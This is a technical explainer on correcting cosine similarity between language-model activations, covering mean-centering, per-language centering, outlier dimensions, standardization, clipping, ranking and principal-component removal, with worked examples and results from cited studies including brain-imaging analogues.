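If an analyst subtracts a general corpus mean from the activations for a set of medical questions, the activations still share a medical component, so their cosines with each other stay fairly high. This is appropriate for comparing the questions with texts on other subjects. For finding which medical questions resemble each other, subtracting the mean of the questions themselves works better because it removes the medical component.

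A corpus mean also has to come from the same kind of text as the activations being centered. Tuomi compared the mean input to Phi-2's feed-forward units on prose with their mean input on other text. The cosine between the two was 0.97 to 0.98 for new prose, 0.76 to 0.84 for code, and 0.02 to 0.05 for a single repeated token. If two means have equal length and cosine c, subtracting one from the other leaves a vector √(2 − 2c) times as long. Subtracting the prose mean would therefore leave 20% to 24% of the offset for new prose and 57% to 69% for code. For the repeated token, it would make the offset longer.

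Finer groupings do not always help much. Tuomi found that digits, word beginnings and word continuations each have their own mean, but these classes accounted for only 2% to 4% of the variance around the overall mean. Subtracting a separate mean at each position matters most for the first few tokens, but it can do harm in templated prompts. If the twelfth token of every prompt is the answer, the mean at position 12 contains the average answer, and subtracting it removes whatever the answers have in common.

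### A separate mean for each language

Group means are most clearly useful in multilingual models, where an analyst may want a sentence's vector to lie close to that of its translation. In *On the Language Neutrality of Pre-trained Multilingual Representations*, Libovický, Rosa and Fraser (2020) assumed that a sentence vector is the sum of a language component and a meaning component. They estimated the language component as the mean vector of many Wikipedia sentences in that language and subtracted it from each sentence vector. They then used cosine similarity to search for each sentence's translation in a parallel corpus of 3,000 sentences. Separately, they trained a linear classifier to identify the language from the sentence vector.

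| Test | Treatment | Multilingual BERT | XLM-RoBERTa | Static word vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finding the translation | None | 0.776 | 0.883 | 0.113 |
| | Per-language centering | 0.838 | 0.923 | 0.496 |
| | Linear map fitted to translations | 0.983 | 0.996 | 0.650 |
| Identifying the language | None | 0.960 | 0.950 | 0.995 |
| | Per-language centering | 0.853 | 0.846 | 0.023 |

Centering closed part of the gap between the languages. In the two transformer models, a linear map fitted to a few thousand translated sentences closed most of the remaining gap, so the representations of the languages in those models differ by more than a shift. Centering did not help with the subtler task of predicting how much editing a machine translation needs, where the correlation between centered cosines and the amount of editing was at most 0.04.

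A linear classifier fitted with the usual cross-entropy loss can identify languages no better than chance if they all have exactly the same mean in its training data. With static word vectors, accuracy did fall to chance, which is 2.3% for 44 languages. In the transformer models, oddly, it stayed near 85%, perhaps because the subtracted means did not exactly match those in the classifier's data. This is a reason to test whether group information is gone after group centering. Even when a linear classifier fails, groups can still differ in their spread or in how their dimensions vary together.

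Libovický and colleagues also left centering out of a word-alignment test, reasoning that it would change all cosine distances by the same amount. The four-point example shows that centering can change them by different amounts.

These models date from 2018 and 2019, and the correction helps some current retrieval models more than others. *SHIFT* (Jang, Hong et al., 2026) encoded 533,000 English passages and their machine translations. For each language, it averaged the difference between the translation and original embeddings, then subtracted that average from the embedding of every document in that language. It measured performance by nDCG@20, a score from 0 to 1 that rewards relevant documents near the top of the first 20 results. Averaged over four benchmarks with English queries, the score rose from 0.633 to 0.737 for multilingual-e5-large, but only from 0.758 to 0.765 for embeddinggemma-300m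 and from 0.715 to 0.717 for bge-m3.

If an analyst's French sample is mostly about sport and the English sample mostly about law, subtracting each language's mean also removes much of the difference between sport and law. Jang and colleagues warn that centering by language may suppress meaning in this way. Using translated pairs solves this problem because the content is the same in both languages, so the two means don't differ by topic.

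Per-language centering makes it impossible to study language identity, because it deletes the differences that such a study would measure. These differences affect the models' output. *ReCoVeR the Target Language* (2025) computes each language's mean over parallel texts, subtracts the average of these means over all languages, and uses the resulting vector to steer a model toward writing in that language. *Language Steering for Multilingual In-Context Learning* (2026) adds the mean difference between English and another language to a model's activations while it processes English examples. This improved performance in the other language for every combination of three models and three datasets.

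Whether to subtract the group mean depends on the comparison, and one study may need both versions. *Leaving the Cave by Breaking the Symmetry* (2026) trains small bilingual models and tests whether both languages represent numerical answers in the same subspace. It subtracts each language's mean over the answers before comparing the subspaces, but keeps the mean when it intervenes on the running model to remove one language's answer subspace from the other's activations. Later methods for removing language information do more than subtract the mean. *Cross-Lingual Representation Alignment by Token-Level Optimal Transport in a Language-Agnostic Space* (2026) lists methods that equalize variances across languages and methods that project whole language subspaces out of the data.

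The same logic applies to any grouping. In the four-point example, subtracting separate means for formal and casual texts leaves the topics perfectly separated, while subtracting a separate mean for each topic makes A1 and B1 identical.

### Why centered cosines are negative on average

The negative average that centering produces has an exact value when the centered vectors are equally long. Let c₁, …, cₙ be the centered vectors. Because they sum to zero, the squared length of their sum is also zero:

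0 = ‖Σcᵢ‖² = Σ‖cᵢ‖² + Σ_{i≠j} cᵢ·cⱼ.

If all n vectors have the same length r, the first sum is nr². The second contains n(n − 1) terms, each equal to r² times a cosine. Dividing by r² and solving for the average gives

mean cosine = −n / (n(n − 1)) = −1/(n − 1).

The average is −1 for two inputs, −0.5 for three, −0.11 for ten and −0.001 for a thousand.

Centering can produce negative cosines between patterns that are not opposed. If three vectors have equal length and the same pairwise cosine ρ, subtracting their mean makes every pairwise cosine −0.5, whether ρ was 0.99 or 0. For n such vectors, the value is −1/(n − 1), which is a better point of comparison than zero.

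Unequal lengths among the centered vectors change their average cosine. Suppose the activations have only one dimension, and nine of ten inputs have a centered value of 1 while the tenth has −9. Thirty-six pairs have a cosine of 1 and nine have −1, for an average of 0.6. A clearly positive average after subtracting the mean of the same inputs therefore suggests that a few of them lie far from the rest, as first tokens with massive activations do.

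Researchers can also attribute the effect of this arithmetic to another step. *Beyond coauthorship* (2026) analyzes embeddings of transportation research papers, whose median cosine fell from 0.833 to −0.010 after subtracting the mean, removing the first principal component and standardizing. It credits the drop to removing the component, on the grounds that this direction encodes the mean. However, a direction that encoded the mean would account for about 83% of the raw vectors' squared length, whereas this one explained 9.6% of the variance. The drop probably came from subtracting the mean, which alone would have brought the average cosine close to zero.

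### How other inputs change the similarity of a pair

When the mean comes from the inputs under study, the similarity of two inputs after centering depends on all the others. For example, u = (1, 0) and v = (0, 1) have a raw cosine of 0, but adding a third input can shift the mean and change their cosine after centering.

| Third input | Mean | Cosine of u and v after centering |
|---|---|---|
| None | (0.5, 0.5) | −1 |
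| (1, 1) | (0.67, 0.67) | −0.8 |
| (−1, −1) | (0, 0) | 0 |
| (−10, −10) | (−3, −3) | 0.96 |

The vectors u and v are the same in every row, and only the mean differs. In a large and varied sample, adding one input barely moves the mean, but changing the mix of inputs can still shift it. For example, doubling the share of code in a text collection moves the mean toward the code activations and changes the cosines between prose passages. Two studies that each subtract the mean of their own inputs can therefore report different similarities for the same pair of sentences in the same model.

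If the mean comes from a fixed reference set, the similarity of a pair does not depend on which other inputs the study includes. The average cosine can also differ from −1/(n − 1), because the study's centered vectors need not sum to zero.

### The dispute over the mean pattern in brain imaging

Brain imaging researchers have argued about centering for more than a decade. Their studies usually have far fewer conditions than a language model study has inputs. Some voxels respond strongly or weakly to every condition, sometimes because of noise. This creates a shared activation pattern that raises the correlations between all conditions and can hide their differences. To remove it, many researchers subtracted each voxel's mean response over all conditions. Garrido and colleagues list 14 studies from 2004 to 2012 that did so. Two of these studies did not mention the step in print, and Garrido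 and colleagues learned of it only by asking.

One objection to subtracting the mean over conditions is that it is a poor estimate of the common pattern. If the response to condition i is a common pattern g plus a specific signal sᵢ, the mean is g plus the average of all the specific signals. Subtracting the mean removes g, but it also subtracts 1/n of every condition's specific signal from each pattern, where n is the number of conditions. With two conditions, half of what remains in each pattern comes from the other condition's signal.

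Their simulation shows how this can mislead. They generated responses to faces and houses in the odd and even runs of an experiment. The face patterns had a correlation of 0.7 between the two halves, and all other correlations were about 0.3, so only faces had a specific signal that repeated across halves. After they subtracted the mean within each half, houses correlated with houses exactly as strongly as faces with faces. If the patterns have equal variance, both correlations are 0.29, and the correlation of faces with houses is −0.29. A researcher could easily conclude that the region responds reliably to houses, but the apparent reliability comes from the subtracted face signal.

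After the subtraction, the region in the simulation still distinguishes faces from houses, because correlations within a category remain higher than those between categories. But Garrido and colleagues argue that the correlations no longer measure how similar or how reliable two patterns are, and that negative correlations have no neural meaning. In RSA, the subtraction is most likely to change the order of the correlations when some conditions have much larger variance than others or some pairs have much larger covariance. Garrido and colleagues advise researchers to skip the subtraction in most analyses.

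Subtracting the mean addresses a real problem. When a shared response accounts for nearly all of every pattern, the raw correlations are all close to 1, and small measurement errors can determine their order. Garrido and colleagues accept that removing the common pattern can be important when the covariance between all conditions is extremely high, or when researchers want to compare correlations across brain regions. For these cases, they recommend a statistical model that estimates the common and specific parts separately.

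Which side has the better argument depends largely on the number and balance of the inputs. With a thousand varied texts, each text makes up only 0.1% of the mean and the signals specific to each nearly cancel out, so the mean is a good estimate of what the texts share. With only four conditions, the mean is a poor estimate. A large sample does not help if it is unbalanced. If 900 of 1,000 texts are about the same topic, the mean still contains 90% of that topic's signal.

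### Voxel averages and demeaned time series

A 2025 eLife preprint, *When do measured representational distances reflect the neural representational geometry?*, makes a case for subtracting a mean, but a different one. It concerns within-vector centering. A voxel pools the activity of many thousands of neurons. If each neuron contributes with a random weight w that is never negative, and δⱼ is the difference in neuron j's response to two stimuli, the expected squared difference in one voxel is

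Var(w) Σδⱼ² + E[w]² (Σδⱼ)².

The first term is proportional to the squared distance between the neural patterns. The second depends only on the difference in total activity and can be much larger. With 1,000 neurons whose weights are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the expected squared difference is about 83 if half the neurons respond one unit more strongly to the second stimulus and half respond one unit more weakly. If all of them respond one unit more strongly, it is about 250,000, even though the distance between the neural patterns is the same.

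The excess is the same in every voxel on average, so subtracting each pattern's own mean over voxels removes it. The preprint concludes that this recovers the neural distances up to a common scale under ideal conditions. It gives this as the reason Pearson correlation, which includes this subtraction, has worked well in brain imaging. It recommends Euclidean distance after the same subtraction, because Pearson correlation also equalizes the variance of the patterns, which causes other problems.

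The preprint's public reviewers questioned how far the ideal conditions hold. Neighboring voxels sample overlapping tissue, so their weights are unlikely to be independent. A stimulus may also raise activity across a whole region, for example through arousal, and subtracting the mean would erase that real effect. The argument is weak for artificial networks because the analyst records every unit directly, without pooling.

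One reviewer also cited Ramírez (2017), who warned that subtracting the mean pattern can change the relationships between conditions and called this "representational confusion". The review called the preprint's method "mean-pattern subtraction" too, but Ramírez's warning is about centering, not within-vector centering. Etzel described the same mix-up.

Ramírez's warning also applies to researchers who don't intend to subtract a mean pattern. Many of them demean each voxel's time series, subtracting its average over the whole recording, including the rest periods between stimuli. If activity is zero at rest and stimuli fill a fraction f of the recording, with equal time for each condition, this average is f times the mean over conditions. Demeaning is therefore identical to centering when f = 1 and has almost no effect when f is near 0.

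The length of the rest periods can therefore change the result. Two conditions with patterns (1, 0) and (0, 1) have a raw cosine of 0. After demeaning, the cosine is −0.22 if stimuli fill 20% of the recording, −0.6 if they fill half of it, and −1 if there is no rest, even though the responses to the stimuli are identical in all three cases. Measuring activity relative to a separately estimated resting baseline avoids this dependence if the baseline estimate is accurate.

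## Outlier dimensions: dropping, rescaling, clipping or ranking them

Centering removes an outlier dimension's offset but not its variance, so tone still determined the ranking in the four-point example. Six other treatments deal with extreme values directly. In the formulas below, xⱼ is the value of dimension j in one activation vector x, and μⱼ and σⱼ are that dimension's mean and standard deviation over the reference data.

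| Treatment | Formula | What it keeps |
|---|---|---|
| Leave out extreme tokens | Drop x if its largest absolute entry divided by its median absolute entry exceeds a threshold | All dimensions of the remaining tokens |
| Delete dimensions | xⱼ → 0 for every j on a list | All other dimensions |
| Standardize | xⱼ → (xⱼ − μⱼ)/σⱼ | Every dimension, and the correlations between them |
| Clip (winsorize) | xⱼ → min(max(xⱼ, aⱼ), bⱼ) | All values between the limits aⱼ and bⱼ |
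| Rank | xⱼ → position of xⱼ among the sorted entries of x | The order of the entries within each vector |
| Apply the model's normalization | xⱼ → γⱼxⱼ / rms(x), with a learned gain γⱼ | What the next part of the network receives |

### Leaving out tokens

Leaving out tokens suits massive activations, which occur at only a few positions, usually the first. McClendon and colleagues found that the position can change with the training seed, so they look for the token with the largest activations. An analyst who needs one vector per sentence should leave these tokens out before averaging. This isn't possible when the extreme token is itself the object of study, as with the opening marker that many BERT classifiers use as the sentence vector.

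The tokens that remain after dropping the first position can still share a large offset. In layers 2 to 11 of GPT-2 and RoBERTa, Timkey and van Schijndel found a mean cosine above 0.99 between tokens in the first position. Between tokens in other positions, the mean was 0.623 in GPT-2 and 0.564 in RoBERTa.

The treatment also doesn't help with dimensions that are extreme for most inputs. In *Outlier dimensions favor frequent tokens in language models*, Macocco, Graichen and colleagues (2025) examined the last layer of eight open language models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. They found no massive activations there, but each model had between 4 and 38 dimensions with extreme values on at least half of the inputs.

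### Deleting dimensions

Deleting a few dimensions can reveal structure that they hide. In the later layers of GPT-2 and XLNet, two occurrences of the same word in different sentences looked no more similar than two random words, which suggested that context had almost erased the word's identity. Timkey and van Schijndel deleted the five dimensions that contributed most to the mean cosine of random pairs, and occurrences of the same word became clearly more similar than random words in every layer. The mean cosine itself fell to 0.25 or less in all layers of the four models they tested.

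The result depends on which dimensions count as outliers, and researchers define these differently. Kovaleva, Kulshreshtha and colleagues (2021), in *BERT Busters*, used the model's weights, selecting a dimension if its gain and bias in the normalization step were both at least three standard deviations from the average in at least half of the layers. This gave two dimensions for BERT-base, 308 and 381. Rudman, Chen and Eickhoff (2023), in *Outlier Dimensions Encode Task-Specific Knowledge*, selected every dimension with at least five times the average variance, and found 62 in BERT across all their fine-tuning tasks and random seeds. Macocco and colleagues selected dimensions whose median activation was among the top 1% of all absolute values in the layer. This rule includes dimensions with a large constant activation, even though their variance is zero.

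A list of outlier dimensions made for one layer may not suit another layer or a retrained copy of the model. Most of the last-layer outliers that Macocco and colleagues found were not outliers in earlier layers. More fundamentally, deleting a dimension also deletes the information in it, as removing tone did in the four-point example.

### Standardizing

After standardization every dimension has variance 1, so each accounts for 1/d of the total variance and none can dominate. Standardization rescales each coordinate separately, so it failed when the four points were rotated by 45 degrees. This matters less in most trained transformers, because their outliers do lie along single coordinates. McClendon and colleagues cite work that traces this alignment to Adam, a common training algorithm that scales the update of each weight separately. They also cite a model with 1.4 billion parameters that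 developed none of the usual outliers because its developers trained it with an optimizer chosen to avoid this alignment.

A dimension with a tiny standard deviation causes a different failure. Suppose the four points have a third coordinate that contains only noise, with the value 5.001 for A1 and B2 and 4.999 for A2 and B1. Centering leaves it harmless, but standardization divides it by its standard deviation of 0.001, which gives it the same weight as tone and topic. The vectors for A1, A2, B1 and B2 become (1, 1, 1), (−1, 1, −1), (1, −1, −1) and (−1, −1, 1).

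| Treatment | Cosine A1–A2 (same topic) | Cosine A1–B1 (same tone) | Cosine A1–B2 (neither) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Centering, with the noise coordinate | −0.8 | 0.8 | −1 |
| Standardization, without the noise coordinate | 0 | 0 | −1 |
| Standardization, with the noise coordinate | −0.33 | −0.33 | −0.33 |
| The same, with 0.1 added to each standard deviation | −0.06 | 0.06 | −1.00 |

In the third row, all pairs have a cosine of −1/(n − 1), the value that centering gives to inputs with no structure. Adding a small constant to each standard deviation before dividing fixes this. The constant has to fit the scale of the activations, so a fraction of the median standard deviation is safer than a fixed number. Leaving out dimensions that hardly vary also works.

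Standardizing also works poorly when a dimension's large values are rare. If a fraction p of the inputs have the same large value in a dimension and the rest have 0, the spike's standardized value is √((1 − p)/p), whatever its original size. For a value of 2,000 at one token in 100, the standard deviation is 199 and the spike becomes 9.9, which is still an outlier. A spread of 1 among the other tokens shrinks to 0.005, so ordinary variation in that dimension almost disappears. An analyst should therefore leave out tokens with massive activations before estimating the standard deviations.

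### Clipping and ranking

Clipping replaces values beyond a limit with the limit. A common choice is μⱼ ± 3σⱼ, but the spike inflates the standard deviation and so widens the limits. In the example with one token in 100, the upper limit is 20 + 3 × 199 = 617, so clipping reduces the spike from 2,000 to 617, which is still much larger than the other values. If the spike occurs in 10% of the inputs or more, it lies within three standard deviations of the mean, and clipping doesn't change it. Limits at the 5th and 95th percentiles avoid this problem as long as fewer than 5% of the inputs have the spike.

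Clipping all dimensions at the same limit shrinks a large constant, whereas limits set around each dimension's own mean leave it unchanged. In XLNet's last layer, one dimension averages 180, while the values in the others have a standard deviation of 0.77. If the 180 were constant, it would contribute about 0.99 to every cosine. Clipping all values at ±2.3, three of those standard deviations, would reduce the contribution to about 0.01. But the dimension would then equal 2.3 for almost every input, so any information in its variation would be lost, much as if the dimension had been deleted. Chakraborty and colleagues tested clipping with the participation ratio, so their test is not evidence about pairwise similarity.

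Ranking replaces each entry by its position when the vector's entries are sorted. The Pearson correlation of two vectors of ranks is their Spearman correlation. Ranking needs no reference data, which makes it the easiest treatment to apply to a single pair of vectors. Timkey and van Schijndel point out that outlier dimensions still tend to occupy the top or bottom ranks, but their influence has a ceiling. A dimension that ranks first in both vectors contributes

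3(d − 1) / (d(d + 1)),

which is close to 3/d. At width 768 this is 0.0039, so even five such dimensions add only about 0.02 to the correlation.

Ranking can amplify noise in the ordinary dimensions. Many entries of an activation vector lie close to zero, and their order may be mostly noise, but ranking spaces them as evenly as the large entries. Ranking also does not center the data. If the dimensions have different means and vary little around them, their order is nearly the same for every input, so all pairs of inputs have a high rank correlation. Centering or standardizing each dimension first changes the ranks and can reveal differences between inputs.

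### After the model's own normalization

Most transformers normalize activations before the next sublayer uses them, so an analyst can record the normalized vectors instead of the raw ones. RMSNorm divides each vector by its root mean square and multiplies each dimension by a learned gain γⱼ. LayerNorm subtracts the mean of the vector's own entries, divides by their standard deviation, applies the gain, and usually adds a learned bias βⱼ.

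Normalized vectors are better suited to comparing Euclidean distances across layers. Phi-2's activations grow fivefold between layers 2 and 28, so raw distances are likely to grow with depth even if the directions stay the same. Tuomi found that the length of the mean vector stayed between 6.6 and 10.1 after normalization.

The division in RMSNorm and LayerNorm doesn't affect cosine similarity, because it scales all entries of a vector by the same factor. Any change under RMSNorm comes from the gains, which can make an outlier smaller or larger. LayerNorm's bias can also add an offset. BERT normalizes at the end of every layer, yet one dimension still dominated the cosine similarity of the normalized outputs in layer 11. Kovaleva and colleagues attribute BERT's outliers to unusually large gains and biases in this normalization step. Macocco and colleagues found that 20 of the 39 dimensions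 with unusually large biases in Pythia-12B's final normalization were outlier dimensions.

In two OPT models, by contrast, Tuomi found that the normalization bias almost exactly cancels the offset's effect on the feed-forward units. The raw activations would therefore overstate the offset's influence on those units. The reason to measure after normalization is to compare the next sublayer's inputs, and the outlier diagnostics are still needed afterward.

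### Which treatment agreed best with human judgments

Timkey and van Schijndel tested four of these corrections against human ratings of word similarity, using GPT-2, BERT, RoBERTa and XLNet, all from 2018 or 2019. They took 4,577 word pairs from four datasets (RG65, WS353, SimLex-999 and SimVerb-3500). They averaged each word's vector over 200 to 500 Wikipedia sentences containing it. For every layer, they computed the rank correlation between the model's similarities and the human ratings, and averaged it over the four datasets.

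| Treatment | Agreement with human ratings, compared with raw cosine |
|---|---|
| Standardization | Best overall; higher everywhere except in BERT's early layers |
| Ranking | Higher in all layers of all models, but often by less than standardization or top-component removal |
| Removing the top seven components | Generally higher, but still poor in the last layers of GPT-2 and RoBERTa |
| Centering alone | Substantially higher in most models, but not in the last layers of GPT-2 and XLNet |

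Centering failed in those last layers because one to three dimensions there have exceptionally high variance. In BERT's early layers, by contrast, dropping the top dimension barely changed the cosines in the embedding layer (r² of 0.999) and changed them little in the first layer (0.894). Standardization therefore had little to correct in these layers, and it may have done harm by amplifying low-variance dimensions, though Timkey and van Schijndel did not test this.

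After the simple corrections, the last layers agreed with human ratings about as well as the middle layers, or better. Earlier studies had found that this agreement fell sharply in the last layers, and some researchers concluded that these layers specialize in the training task and lose general word meaning. The corrected results show that the last layers retain this information, but outlier dimensions had distorted the cosine similarities used to measure it.

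This is good evidence for standardization as a first choice when comparing word meanings in models of that generation. The test does not cover comparisons between individual tokens or sentences, because averaging over hundreds of sentences removes most of what context adds to a word. It also omits deletion and clipping. In a newer test, Parupudi found a gain from ranking in encoders with a dominant dimension, which is consistent with the result for standardization.

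### Whether the network depends on the dominant dimensions

Cosine similarity dominated by one to three dimensions might still summarize a network fairly if the network also relies mainly on those dimensions. Timkey and van Schijndel tested this by setting each dimension in the last four layers to zero, one at a time, and measuring the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the model's predicted probabilities before and after, over 10,000 predictions per model. In the final layers of GPT-2 and XLNet, zeroing the dimensions that dominate cosine hardly changed the predictions. The mismatch was smaller in BERT. Outlier dimensions often did affect predictions more than other dimensions, but not nearly in proportion to their share of the cosine.

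A large activation can have a small effect if the weights that multiply it are small. An activation of 180 multiplied by a weight of 0.001 adds 0.18, while an activation of 1 multiplied by a weight of 0.5 adds 0.5. Cosine similarity is computed from the activations without these weights, so the 180 enters at its full size.

Earlier results from Kovaleva and colleagues seem to contradict this. They disabled BERT's dimensions 308 and 381 in every layer by setting their gains and biases to zero, which changed 48 of about 110 million parameters. The loss on predicting masked words rose from 2.30 to 4.53. In RoBERTa, disabling two dimensions raised it from 1.99 to 7.85, while disabling two random dimensions had almost no effect. BERT models already fine-tuned for specific tasks lost up to 44 points, with the largest drop on rating sentence similarity.

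The two results are compatible because the experiments changed different layers. Disabling a dimension throughout the network disturbs every later computation that uses it, whereas Timkey and van Schijndel changed a single layer near the output. Kovaleva and colleagues also disabled the two dimensions in BERT's last layer alone, and the model kept working. Disabling them in the last two layers raised the loss only to 2.67, and the loss kept rising as earlier layers were included. BERT can also learn to work without these dimensions. When Kovaleva and colleagues disabled them before fine-tuning, no task lost more than 2.9 points.

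Even in the last layer, the effect of removing outlier dimensions differs between models. Macocco and colleagues set all outlier dimensions in that layer to zero in eight newer models, then tested how well the models predicted the next token after each of 50,000 Wikipedia passages. Zeroing the same number of random dimensions never changed accuracy by more than 0.1 points.

| Model | Outlier dimensions | Accuracy, full model | Accuracy without them | Distinct tokens predicted, full model | Distinct tokens without them |
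|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-12B | 36 | 43.0% | 34.3% | 7,504 | 11,116 |
| Mistral-7B | 28 | 46.6% | 41.9% | 6,334 | 7,098 |
| Llama-3-8B | 12 | 49.2% | 41.8% | 8,034 | 12,030 |
| OLMo-2-13B | 24 | 52.1% | 41.0% | 8,317 | 13,320 |
| Qwen-14B | 38 | 49.9% | 32.2% | 8,171 | 11,233 |
| Stable-12B | 23 | 49.4% | 30.2% | 8,029 | 1,821 |
| OPT-13B | 4 | 42.7% | 42.5% | 7,911 | 9,026 |
| Gemma-9B | 6 | 48.4% | 48.0% | 8,229 | 8,539 |

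OPT-13B and Gemma-9B behave like GPT-2 and XLNet, but the other six lose 5 to 19 points. So the claim that outlier dimensions are irrelevant to a model's behavior does not hold in general.

### Needing a dimension and letting it decide similarity

None of these losses shows that an outlier dimension should determine which inputs look similar, because zeroing a dimension removes both its average value and its variation around that average. The network may depend on the average, but only the variation can distinguish one input from another.

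Macocco and colleagues found that the outlier dimensions in the first five models in the table raise the scores of very common tokens such as "the" and "in", whatever the context. In Pythia-12B, these dimensions add about 5 to the score of "the" when the model correctly predicts "States", roughly as much as when it predicts "the". The other dimensions outweigh this increase when a rarer word fits better. Such a constant helps prediction because common words are often the right guess, and centering removes it from the comparison without changing the model. However, it is only roughly constant. In Pythia-12B, the values of several outlier dimensions rise or fall with the frequency of the predicted token, and centering does not remove that variation.

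A better test replaces a dimension with its average instead of zero. Tuomi did this for the coordinates with massive activations at layer 16 of Phi-2, using only 16 sentences. The loss rose by 0.086, compared with 0.493 when Tuomi removed the component along the mean direction at the same layer. Most of the variation in those coordinates at that layer evidently has little effect on Phi-2's predictions, so an analyst has little reason to use a similarity score that depends mainly on it.

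Even when variation in an outlier dimension carries information, that information may be irrelevant to the study. Puccetti, Rogers and colleagues (2022), in *Outlier Dimensions that Disrupt Transformers are Driven by Frequency*, found that the size of BERT's and RoBERTa's outlier dimensions correlates with how often a token occurred in the training data. For dimension 381 in BERT, the correlation peaked in layers 4 to 6, where disabling the dimension also did the most harm. The outliers also help direct attention to punctuation and to the markers at the start and end of the input, a pattern that disappeared when they were disabled. A similarity score that depends on such a dimension will rate two rare words as alike because both are rare, which is misleading in a study of meaning, though useful if the study is about word frequency.

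Frequency is unlikely to explain all outlier dimensions, because Puccetti and colleagues also found two in an image classifier. Disabling both lowered its accuracy on 100 categories from 92.5% to 84.9%. The two language studies also found opposite effects on common tokens. Without its outliers, BERT predicted them more often, while most of the models that Macocco and colleagues tested predicted them less often. Macocco and colleagues point to differences in the kind of model and the definition of an outlier as reasons for the disagreement. It may also matter that Puccetti and colleagues disabled the dimensions in all layers, which damaged the whole computation. A badly impaired model may mostly predict common words, as Pythia-12B did early in training, before it had developed its outlier dimensions.

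In some models, the variation in outlier dimensions is what an analyst would want to measure. Rudman and colleagues fine-tuned eight small models on five tasks with two possible answers, such as whether a film review is positive. They then used only the highest-variance dimension for each task, predicting one answer above a threshold and the other below it. Average accuracy fell only from 81.9% to 79.7% in GPT-2, but from 83.6% to 69.4% in BERT and from 88.2% to 71.2% in RoBERTa. The highest-variance dimension is not always the most informative. On a question-answering task, using BERT's fifth-largest outlier dimension came within 0.6% of the full model's accuracy, while using the largest reduced accuracy by more than 22%.

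Rudman and colleagues also report that dimensions with more variance give better results on the tasks. This may be partly because they tried thresholds in steps of 0.5, which are coarse for a dimension that varies by less than 1 but small for one that ranges over hundreds. The GPT-2 result does not depend on the step size, and it is a clear reason not to delete outlier dimensions routinely. In a GPT-2 model fine-tuned to recognize positive reviews, deleting the largest outlier dimension would discard a value that separates positive from negative reviews almost as well as the whole vector. Standardization would keep that value but give it the same weight as each of the other 767 dimensions.

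## Removing the top principal components

Top-component removal finds the directions with the most variance and deletes the part of every vector that lies along them. It can isolate a dominant direction that runs across many coordinates, which standardization and coordinate deletion cannot do because they treat one coordinate at a time. It also deletes any signal in the removed directions, so the main decision is which components to remove.

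### The algorithm

The analyst chooses a number of components, D, and then takes three steps.

1. Compute the mean μ over the reference data and subtract it from every vector x, which gives c = x − μ.
2. Compute the covariance matrix of the centered reference data and take the D eigenvectors with the largest eigenvalues, p₁, …, p_D, each with length 1.
3. Replace every centered vector c with c − (c·p₁)p₁ − … − (c·p_D)p_D.

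Centering has to come before removing the top principal components. In uncentered data with a large offset, the direction with the largest sum of squares is close to the direction of the mean, so removing it mostly removes the offset and can leave the dominant variance in place.

Step 3 also has to use the centered vector c. *All-but-the-Top* (Mu and Viswanath, 2017) gives a formula that instead subtracts the raw vector x's projections from c, which puts part of the offset back with the opposite sign. In the four-point example, that formula turns A1 and A2 into (−100, 1) and B1 and B2 into (−100, −1). The cosine between A1 and B1 is then 0.9998, the same as before any correction, whereas the steps above give −1.

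Removing a component is the same as deleting a coordinate only when the component lies exactly along that coordinate's axis. After a 45-degree rotation of the centered four points, deleting the first coordinate leaves A1 with a cosine of −1 to A2 and 1 to B1, so the texts still group by tone. Removing the first component instead gives A1 a cosine of 1 to A2 and −1 to B1, as it did before the rotation.

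After the top D principal components are removed, the data have no variance in those D directions. An analyst who whitens afterward must leave those directions out to avoid dividing by zero.

### From sentence vectors to word vectors

Arora, Liang and Ma (2017) popularized the method in *A Simple but Tough-to-Beat Baseline for Sentence Embeddings*. They represented a sentence by a weighted average of its word vectors. A word with frequency p(w) gets the weight a/(a + p(w)), where a is a small constant, so common words count less. They then removed one component, computed from the sentence vectors of the whole dataset.

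With GloVe word vectors, smooth inverse frequency weighting improved performance by about 5% and removing the top principal component improved it by about 10%, according to *Harbsafe-162* (2020). *A Critique of the Smooth Inverse Frequency Sentence Embeddings* (2019) points out that Arora and colleagues compared their full method with an unweighted average that still contained that component. When the component was removed from both averages, the weighted one still did better, but by less, so some of the apparent benefit of the weighting came from the removal.

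Later variants changed what to subtract. Ethayarajh's variant, as described in *Investigating the Effects of Word Substitution Errors on Sentence Embeddings* (2018), subtracts five components, each multiplied by its own weight. A weight below 1 shrinks a component without deleting it. *Parameter-free Sentence Embedding via Orthogonal Basis* (2018) removes from each sentence the components that correlate most with it, and reports better results than removing the same components from every sentence.

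Removing different components from different vectors can distort their measured similarity. Suppose the components are the coordinate axes and the two vectors are (3, 2) and (2, 3), which have a cosine of 0.92. Removing the strongest component from each leaves (0, 2) and (2, 0), which have a cosine of 0 because each vector lost a different direction.

Mu and Viswanath removed the top components from the word vectors themselves, computing the mean and components over the whole vocabulary. In vectors of width 300, the variance fell almost exponentially over roughly the first ten components and then leveled off. They removed three components from word2vec and two from GloVe, and recommended removing about d/100 components from vectors of width d. This rule gives about 8 components at width 768 and 41 at width 4,096.

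| Test (scores × 100) | word2vec, raw | word2vec, processed | GloVe, raw | GloVe, processed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word similarity, average of seven datasets | 60.7 | 61.7 | 59.4 | 61.9 |
| Sentence similarity | 60.9 | 61.5 | 49.2 | 56.8 |
| Word analogies | 72.9 | 73.4 | 76.9 | 77.2 |

GloVe accounted for most of the improvement, especially on sentence similarity. Mu and Viswanath describe the gain on word similarity as consistent across all seven datasets, but GloVe's score on one of them, RG65, fell from 77.0 to 74.4. They suggest that analogy scores improved little because solving an analogy involves subtracting word vectors, which already cancels the mean and part of the dominant components. The processed vectors had both the mean and the top components removed, so the scores don't show how much centering alone would have helped.

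### Why the top components tracked word frequency

When Mu and Viswanath plotted words by their first two principal components, a word's position visibly depended on its frequency. A likely reason is that common words receive more training updates than rare ones. Word frequencies also span several orders of magnitude, so they can produce some of the largest differences in a vocabulary. Removing these components can help a test of meaning because two equally frequent words can have unrelated meanings.

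The top components of other data may encode something else. Mu and Viswanath make this point about the method of Arora and colleagues, which computes its component from the dataset under study. That component may encode what news articles have in common if the dataset is a set of headlines, or what tweets do if it is a set of tweets. After centering, the first component is the direction in which the activations vary most, which could reflect the inputs' length, language or topic.

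Shravan centered the input embeddings of six current language models and looked up the nearest neighbors of individual words. In DeepSeek-V3-Base, the five nearest neighbors of "run" were all variants of the same word with different capitalization, spacing or punctuation, and none was a related form such as "running" or "ran". Spelling therefore strongly influences these vectors after centering, so an analyst can't assume that their top components encode only frequency.

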